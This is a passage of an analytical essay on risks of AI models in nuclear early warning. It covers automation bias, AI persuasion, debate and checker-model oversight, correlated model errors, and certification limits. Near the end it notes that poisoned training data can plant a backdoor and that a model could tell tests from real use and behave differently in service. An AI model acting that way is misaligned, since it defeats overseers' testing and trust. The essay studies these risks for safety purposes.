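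In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed a wrong algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice, so when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. Training may explain the difference, but Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

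Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues. That figure probably overstates distrust. If only half the trials contained correct advice, participants must have rejected it nearly nine times in ten. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is sensible when nobody can check the advice. But in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random.

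*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on human-AI teams. It combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and reports differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. On average, teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but did 0.54 worse than the better partner when it was the AI.

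Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same study. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and the team reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the team reached 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine. If so, an officer's veto could improve the results of a mediocre model and worsen those of an excellent one, even if the officer and the rules stayed the same.

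This affects experts too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, including decisions by dermatologists and other medical specialists. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI contradicted people correctly in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. On those averages, people would have been about 3.5 percentage points more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

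*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges, too, often override algorithms. It cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at using information it lacked. The study included only 62 judges, so this finding is suggestive at best. Officers who know things the model was never given could have a similar advantage.

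The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from a student thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators in each and 105 seconds to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but a supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Among people who had seen the AI perform reliably, 31.4% struck first, compared with 8.8% of people who had no AI.

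Most participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human analyst, so they might have deferred to any confident adviser. Tao also tested only one crisis. But participants could see all the evidence behind the AI's estimate, and nearly a third still launched. Officers might be more careful because the stakes are real, but they would also have far more data to read, and perhaps years of good experience with the system.

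### When the machine argues its case

A model that cannot prove its assessment may still persuade an officer to accept it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI persuasion on British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

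The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had lied.

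The results may not fully apply to a warning centre, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade and a warning centre would not. The typical conversation also lasted 14 minutes, longer than many officers would have. Officers would know more about missiles than members of the public know about policy, but knowledge gave limited protection in the study. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively a lot.

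When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes the finding less worrying for elections, but an officer would decide within minutes, while the effect is strongest.

### Remedies that must work within minutes

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. It relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. Suppose one model argues that an alarm is false because no radar has confirmed it. The other replies that the relevant radar has been out of service since 3 a.m. and links to the maintenance record. The officer then has to check one record instead of the whole assessment.

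Debate would help less if the two sides disagreed about whether a government would risk a nuclear war over a disputed province, because no record could settle that. Reading two 150-word arguments would also take over a minute of the roughly three minutes that leaders might have after a submarine launch. The persuasion results suggest that a centre should limit both sides to the same short length, because otherwise the model that made the most claims might win.

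Another remedy is to have a weaker model, which engineers understand better, check the stronger one's reasoning. It could do this in seconds if the reasoning consisted of simple steps. But suppose an assessment has 20 steps and the checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. About 64% of sound assessments would then draw at least one objection, and officers would soon learn to ignore the objections.

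The weaker model might also defer to the stronger one. Tao gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same five crises. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the last crisis, but after reliable advice GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. The models are old and the runs few, but the results are a good reason to have a checker reach its own judgment before it receives the stronger model's conclusion.

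Officers can work independently in the same way. Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. A warning centre could have both officers judge at once, so the second opinion would take almost no extra time.

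However, the procedure lets through more of the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% under ordinary advice. The procedure also depends on people who can do the task unaided. Its worst results were on hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time. If officers had no idea how to read the track of a new weapon, asking a second one would likewise be little better than guessing.

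### A record built on ordinary launches

Officers would not need to check every assessment if the model had a good enough record. American crews track thousands of launches, and they usually learn within half an hour what each missile was and where it went. A model could record its prediction before then. DIU favours bidders that can validate their software against "representative operational test cases" and store several years of data, which would make such a record possible. If a model identified 3,000 launches in a row without error, officers could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar launches was below about 0.1%.

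A record like this would justify trust in detection and tracking, but much less in attack assessment, because none of the launches would have been a nuclear attack on the United States. Regional wars offer a harder test, because many of the missiles are fired in real attacks. The model could predict which country a salvo was meant for, and the impacts would show whether it was right. But these attacks would still be mostly conventional and between countries already at war, which makes them much easier to expect than a surprise nuclear strike.

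Ordinary launches could also teach officers when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro results and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When people received the AI's explanations without learning the right answers, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they received both, teams did about 0.3 better, though the margin of error included zero. This compares different experiments, so it does not prove that feedback caused the improvement. A warning crew would get such feedback on launches and drills, but almost none on attacks.

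Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Training may reduce such errors. Among Tao's participants who had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier crisis, only 9.1% launched. But Tao tested them only on an alarm that the other evidence did not support, so it is unclear whether they had learned to spot a bad warning or would have ignored a good one too.

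### Warnings that leaders already take on trust

Defenders of AI can reply that no leader has ever been able to check a warning personally. In 1979 Brzezinski nearly advised retaliation based on two telephone calls. If leaders may act on what officers tell them, it seems odd to forbid them to act on a more accurate source.

This reply defeats any absolute rule against acting on unchecked warnings. But someone else in the chain can often check a warning that the president cannot. In 1979 officers with direct sensor feeds rejected a warning that had convinced the White House. If no one on duty could check a model's assessment, that protection would disappear at the stage where it worked in 1979. Officers have not always been able to check warnings, however, since Petrov had to decide how far to trust an alarm he could not check directly.

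Leaders can also take easily reversed steps, such as moving the president to safety, on a warning that would not justify a nuclear launch. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can wait for the impacts, the only conclusive check, but a country that fears losing its forces cannot.

### When refusal is the mistake

Human control did not prevent the American cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

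Suppose a model is right with probability m and an officer with probability o, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

m(1 − o) ÷ [m(1 − o) + o(1 − m)]

If the model is right 99% of the time and the officer 90%, the model is right in about eleven of every twelve disagreements. An officer who overruled it without a specific reason would usually be making a mistake. But the 99% figure would come mostly from ordinary launches. If the model's accuracy fell to 80% in a real crisis and the officer's stayed at 90%, the model would be right in only about 31% of disagreements. Whether overruling the model is a mistake therefore depends on its accuracy in a real crisis, which nobody has measured.

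The harm from overruling a correct model depends on which way it disagrees with the officers. If they believe an attack is under way and the model correctly classifies the warning as a false alarm, overruling it could start a nuclear war. If only the model detects an attack, overruling it loses warning time, but a country with survivable forces could still retaliate.

A government could therefore let an uncheckable assessment delay a launch, but never justify one. Officers would still pass the alarm to leaders, along with the model's assessment that it might be false. An enemy planning a first strike would then try to make the model classify a real attack as a false alarm. A government that feared losing its weapons would be reluctant to accept the rule.

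## One failure in many systems: shared models across warning networks and rivals

Officers who cannot check a model's assessment can still ask whether a second source agrees with it. Agreement adds evidence only if the two sources would rarely be wrong together. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent systems fail at once. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused screens at both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon to show nonexistent missiles, so the two displays were not independent evidence of an attack.

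Dual phenomenology protects against false alarms from causes that affect only one type of sensor, such as sunlight on clouds. If the same general-purpose model interprets both feeds, one mistake could produce a false alarm on each.

### What a second channel is worth

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000 per day. The system detected 99% of attacks and raised one false alarm per 1,000 days, so each alarm had about a 1% chance of being real. Suppose a satellite channel and a radar channel each perform that well. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and both channels would detect about 98 of them.

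If the channels fail independently, both raise a false alarm on the same day with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That makes 10 false double alarms in ten million days. A double alarm is therefore real in 98 cases out of 108, or about 91%.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. The shared cause alone then produces a double alarm with probability 0.0001, and coincidences among the rest add 0.0009 × 0.0009:

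0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001008

There are about 1,106 double alarms in ten million days, of which about 1,008 are false and only 98, or about 9%, are real.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms in ten million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 83% |
| 1% | 110 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,008 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

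A better model would not necessarily help. If it removed every false alarm that affected only one channel, each channel would raise a tenth as many false alarms, but an alarm on both channels would still be only 9% likely to be real.

In a crisis with a 1-in-100 daily chance of attack, a double alarm would be about 99% likely to be real even with the shared cause, so officers would be right to believe it. But the shared cause would raise the chance of a false double alarm during a month-long crisis from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 330.

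### How one model could join the channels

A model shared across warning sensors does most harm with real objects, such as those in space launches, tests and exercises. If a country launches a satellite on a new type of rocket from an unfamiliar site, an infrared satellite could correctly detect the plume and a radar could correctly track the rocket, but a model reading both feeds could mistake it for a missile in each. Sunlight on clouds would be less dangerous because the radar would give the model nothing to misread. Human crews have this weakness too, since the same officers often judge both feeds.

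A centre could run a separate copy of the model on each feed, so that its reading of the satellite data could not influence its reading of the radar data. But identical copies have learned the same mistakes, and models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which tested four language models on the features of 300 writing systems, reports that the models' false positives leaned the same way on the same features, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). Writing systems have little to do with missiles, but few people write about them, and the same is true of much of nuclear warning.

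Suppliers can also link separate warning systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems includes integrating NC3, and describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies. Two contractors could win separate contracts for satellite and radar software and build both on the same AI company's model.

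A company that supplies the models for both warning channels might update them on the same night and introduce the same fault in each. A warning centre could instead update one channel at a time and compare it with the other for a few months. This would catch a fault that appears during ordinary launches, though not one that appears only during an attack.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

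Engineers met this problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote. The expected benefit depends on the programs rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a simplified anti-missile system in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide whether simulated radar echoes came from a threat and, if so, signal for an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a well-tested reference program.

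The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers made the same subtle rounding error when comparing angles. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. The programmers worked separately and still made the same errors, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

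Critics blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had concluded only that the failures were not independent. They added that a NASA-led group had since found the same in 20 programs developed with a method similar to the critics' own.

Their reply also contains the best argument for redundancy. An average program failed in about 7 cases in 10,000, while a majority vote of three programs failed in about 4 in 100,000, a roughly seventeenfold reduction. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures several hundredfold, to about one in a million.

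In the two-channel example, independent channels would raise a false double alarm about once in 2,700 years, so nobody can confirm such a low rate by waiting for failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

### Whether better models err more alike

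Knight and Leveson's students shared a specification and some habits of thought, while language models may share training text, training methods and even an earlier model from which they were built. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

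Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because they are usually right. Their score is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version of the score, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 91%, the score would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues also took into account which wrong answers each model favoured and how strongly. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

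The finding extends to recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

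n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three frontier judges were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones.

On these figures, the more capable judges would still be wrong together less often. Two of the frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with about 16% for two of the weaker open-weight judges, which were right 66% of the time and had a correlation of 0.20. But capability reduced errors made by only one judge even more than it reduced joint errors, so a second opinion added less. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of AI in expert services, builds this pattern into a theoretical model, but also cites evidence that real differences between AI models remain.

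Correlated errors matter a great deal to a warning centre because false alarms are rare. If a tenth of each channel's false alarms have a common cause, the correlation between the channels' errors is only about 0.1. If the correlation were 0.56, an alarm from both channels on an ordinary day would be less than 2% likely to be real. However, comparing written answers is very different from reading missile tracks, and no public study seems to have measured the correlation for warning data.

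Political forecasting is closer to attack assessment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. The models are also no longer current. Still, a government that asked three models about the chance of war might learn little more than it would from asking one.

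Adding more models may help less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among the models could have solved those problems. The finding rests on only 17 cases, though, and mistakes in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

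Voting can also discard a correct answer from one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

However, some evidence suggests that two leading models need not share their weaknesses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave models a deviation score on each of 62 tasks, a small set. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while correlations within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90.

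The proposals from Depp and Scharre and from Lowther and McGiffin to compare differently designed algorithms therefore remain sensible, as long as someone measures how often the algorithms fail together. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of the weaker open-weight judges. Pairing a frontier model with a weaker one would make their agreement more informative. But the weaker model would disagree more often because of its own mistakes, and officers might learn to ignore it.

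### Attacks that work on more than one model

Shared weaknesses would also help an opponent. In the earlier example, an opponent with an independent 30% chance of fooling each type of sensor had a 9% chance of faking a confirmed attack. Suppose the opponent instead targets the models that interpret the data, with a 30% chance of fooling the first, and a trick that works on one model also works on the other half the time. The chance of faking a confirmed attack rises to 15%. If the same model reads both feeds and the trick always works on both, the chance is 30%.

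The Go experiments give mixed evidence on how well such tricks transfer. The program trained to beat KataGo won few games against two other superhuman programs, but a strong human player used the same trick to beat one of them, Leela Zero. An exact attack may therefore fail on a second model even when the idea behind it works. The research on shared mistakes concerns ordinary questions, so it makes transfer between language models more plausible but doesn't establish it. An opponent who practised on a public model would gain more if both channels used versions of it.

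### Rivals with related models

Related models can also end up on opposite sides of a conflict. TRT World's *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar* carries a Reuters report that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army built ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool, on Meta's Llama 2. They adapted the model with 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has little power to enforce them once a model is public. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT was in service.

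A model can also inherit from another without using its weights. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found widespread use of distillation by PLA-linked researchers. Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model for use entirely inside Chinese military networks.

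The Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to procurement records cited in a report by two US House committees (*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026).

Buyers may not know which model theirs was built on. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten AI 3.0 is a civilian model, and there is no public evidence that two rivals use related models in their nuclear warning systems. But a government that didn't want its warning system to share a base model with its opponent's would have to check what its own model was built on.

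Suppose two rivals use related models to interpret each other's alerts, and each model has a 20% chance of mistaking a precaution, such as dispersing bombers, for preparations to attack. If the models err independently, both sides misread each other in 4% of crises and at least one does in 36%. If they always err together, both figures are 20%. A calm government might hold back and reassure an alarmed one. Shared models are therefore worse if a crisis escalates only when both sides are alarmed, but independent models are worse if one alarmed government is enough.

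If both sides misread each other, each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other's fear. Training text could cause both sides to make this mistake if, as Panda and Reddie argue, writing on nuclear strategy overrepresents threats and resolve.

American and Chinese specialists have proposed remedies for a related danger, in which one side's automated cyber defence looks like an attack to the other. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could explain an accident before the other retaliated. It also notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 balloon incident. If both sides' models misread an event in the same way, a hotline would help only if the people using it doubted their own model.

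### Replies to the worry about rivals

Shared models might make rivals easier to predict. Before an exercise, a government could give a related model the information its rival would have and see whether it classified the planned movements as an attack. If it did, the government could change the plan or give more notice. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity between AI agents could help them cooperate, and also to scheme. But the same test would help a government disguise a real attack as an exercise. Each side would also have to guess what secret data and instructions the other had added to its model.

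Models still differ in the nuclear choices they recommend. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 27 of the 28 pairs among eight models differed significantly in the escalation scenarios. Country of origin explained little. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, threatened nuclear force most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, was the least escalatory overall. These results are good evidence that current models would not all give the same advice, but weaker evidence that their errors are independent. One model may recommend nuclear threats far more often than another even though both associate such threats with the same country, as most of the eight did with North Korea.

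The most practical reply is that nuclear networks are isolated and classified, but this only partly solves the problem. Isolation should stop a supplier's faulty update from reaching two rivals at once, and secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to test tricks. Each military would also adapt its model with its own data, which could make the two models behave differently. However, isolation does not remove what a model learned before it entered the network. The PLA unit's model was meant to run on a closed network, yet it had learned from an American model's outputs. Secrecy would also prevent either government from measuring how often the two models make the same mistake.

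## Certifying a general-purpose model for nuclear use

A model would need approval before it could be used in a warning system, and American approval procedures were developed for equipment with a fixed job. The best-known procedures, the rules for nuclear surety (the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons), contain little about warning.

### Weapons rules and warning rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) replaced an older directive with the same number, 3150.02. Under its four standards, the armed forces must prevent:

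- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned
- deliberate arming or launch, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority
- inadvertent arming or launch, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon

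"Prevent" here means making an event as unlikely as possible, not ruling it out. The services must certify procedures, people, equipment and software before nuclear operations begin and keep evaluating them afterwards.

A false warning could start a nuclear war without breaching any of these standards. If a model's error convinced officers that an attack was under way and the president ordered a launch, the order would be genuine, the crews would have authority to obey it, and the weapons would work as designed. The instruction also defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. The definition does not clearly include a warning satellite or an analyst's software. The instruction mentions command and control but leaves the details to a classified directive.

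Warning systems have a separate certification. The military calls the network that carries warnings to the president the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the network's rules as of 2011, which later rules may have replaced. (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute is not the Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) Warning data had to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. An instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs set the standards, an office in Strategic Command certified the satellite data, and review boards controlled changes to equipment and procedures. A U.S. Air Force instruction for warning units also cites NORAD rules on "change control" and "test control" for the same network.

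The 2011 rules state that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", only traded off against the ability to detect launches. They also set different standards for different users. Theatre commanders, whose troops may have only minutes to take cover, accept more false reports in return for speed, while strategic warning has to be unambiguous. A model with a good record of warning troops about short-range missiles would have earned that record under the looser standard. Because the two kinds of warning share satellites and some ground equipment, moving software from one to the other might look easier than it is.

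According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for independent operational testing, the Air Force tested the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit, along with its ground software, from 27 September to 11 October 2012 and held a further trial from 15 April to 17 May 2013. The system detected and reported every missile event, real or simulated, during the tests. Strategic Command, which had planned to use the results in its own certification decision, certified the satellite and its ground systems on 23 August 2013. New warning software still enters service this way. Space Operations Command (2025) announced that in September a warning squadron had accepted a new system for processing satellite data.

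Recent AI policy adds general duties but no test for AI used in nuclear warning. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a model that only wrote assessments would probably fall outside it. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". On 5 June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), his memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system or "materially modify" it.

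Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the Trump administration's memorandum replaced the Biden administration's memorandum and its attached guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration had repeated the American pledge of human control a month before issuing its memorandum, but a pledge does not give certifiers anything they can measure.

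The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a new Navy strategy adopts the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That view may be defensible for logistics software, but delay does much less harm in nuclear warning, where a working system already exists. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting thought testing was already lagging behind the development of uses for AI. No public American rule seems to cover how to certify a general-purpose model for warning.

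### How long a test would take

In the earlier example, an alarm on an ordinary day was as likely to be real as false only if the system raised no more than one false alarm in 100,000 days. Suppose certifiers wanted to confirm that rate by running a model on live data and waiting. If the daily chance of a false alarm is f, the chance of n days without one is (1 − f)ⁿ. Certifiers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below f once a clean run that long would have happened less than 5% of the time:

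(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

Under the statistical rule of three, a model would have to run for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is no higher than one in 100,000 days. If it raised one false alarm during the test, the test would have to last about 1,300 years.

Put the other way round, a clean test supports a claim about a third as long as the test itself:

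| Length of a test with no false alarms | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 48 days, the two dated SBIRS trials combined | Fewer than one false alarm in 16 days |
| 1 year | Fewer than one in 4 months |
| 10 years | Fewer than one in 3.3 years |
| 30 years | Fewer than one in 10 years |
| 820 years | Fewer than one in 274 years |

The first row doesn't mean that Strategic Command was careless in 2013. Engineers understood how the sensor worked, they had decades of experience with older infrared satellites, and ground radars would check what it reported. Certifiers have always relied on such knowledge to judge decades of service from a few weeks of testing, and they would have far less of it for a general-purpose model.

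Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in 1993 that it would take too much testing to show that life-critical software, such as flight controls, is reliable enough. A common target for such software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one copy would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate this. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, and concluded that these need too much testing as well.

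Extra copies help even less for a warning system. Ten thousand copies of a model on live duty would all monitor the same sky on the same day, so they would provide almost no more evidence than one.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after a system has run for a time T without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it survives a further time t is

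T ÷ (T + t)

After ten years without a false alarm, the chance of ten more is only one in two. To put the chance of a false alarm tomorrow at 1 in 100,000, the observer would need about 100,000 days without one, or 274 years. This is shorter than the 820 years needed for a 95% guarantee because it gives only an average estimate. An observer can get there sooner only by starting with good reasons to trust the system, and then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than the test.

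### Replaying the past and simulating the rest

The amount of recorded data limits how much testing on recordings can show. A thousand copies of a model, each working at ten times normal speed, could process 300,000 days of recordings in a month, but nobody has that many. Thirty years of recordings would support a claim of one false alarm in ten years, and replaying them would not strengthen that claim. The older recordings would also come from satellites that the Space Force has retired.

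Engineers can simulate the centuries of test data they lack, but the result is only as good as the simulation. Suppose the simulation omits something that happens on one real day in 1,000, and the model raises a false alarm on one in ten of those days. The model could get through 300,000 simulated days without a false alarm and still raise one every 10,000 days in service on average, ten times the target rate. To rule this out, engineers would have to know that such omitted events happen less than once in 10,000 days, and confirming that by observation would take about 82 years.

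Testers can't easily guess what their tests leave out. Someone writing a simulator in 1978 would probably not have thought to include test software leaking into the live display, and the designers of Oko did not allow for the sunlight that fooled it. Testers may also leave out dangers they already know about. In its report on the 2019 tests of SBIRS, DOT&E noted that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats to the system.

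Testing a model for missed attacks is easy, and the difficulty is in showing that the simulated attacks resemble real ones. If a model detects all 299 simulated attacks in a test, testers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of attacks like those. They could run that many in an afternoon.

### What a general-purpose model changes

These limits apply to any software, including what NORAD uses now. With a general-purpose model, certifiers lose several things that help them cope with these limits.

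The most basic requirement for certification is a specification. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, every program had to answer one defined question, and a reference program supplied the right answers. "Report an object whose predicted impact is on American territory" can be specified in the same way. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for deciding whether a launch is the start of a war, because the answer depends on facts that the warning centre does not have. The existing standard's requirement to be "unambiguous" also fits badly. If a damaged radar means that a model can only put the chance of attack "between 10% and 40%", an accurate report is ambiguous, and a certifier who enforced "unambiguous" literally would favour a model that understated its uncertainty.

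A statistical test is also valid only if its inputs resemble those the system will receive in service, in roughly the same proportions. Engineers can approximate this for a satellite message that consists of a position, a motion and a brightness. A 100-word intelligence report, by contrast, could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to sample well, and nobody knows which of them a crisis would produce.

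Testing takes more runs when a model's outputs vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular prompt one time in 20, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the need for most repeat runs, but testers would still need to try rewordings of the prompt.

Model updates also make certification harder. If a supplier replaced its model every three months, each version would have a record of at most 90 days without a false alarm, enough only to claim fewer than one false alarm a month. When engineers patch ordinary software, they can usually trace which functions the patch affects and retest those. Retraining can change most of a network's parameters at once, so it is much harder to tell which earlier test results still hold.

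The supplier usually keeps the training data too. The June memorandum's ban on outside modification protects a model after delivery, but certifiers would still not know what data it was trained on. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might also pass all of these tests and behave differently in operation.

### Freezing the model or confining it to advice

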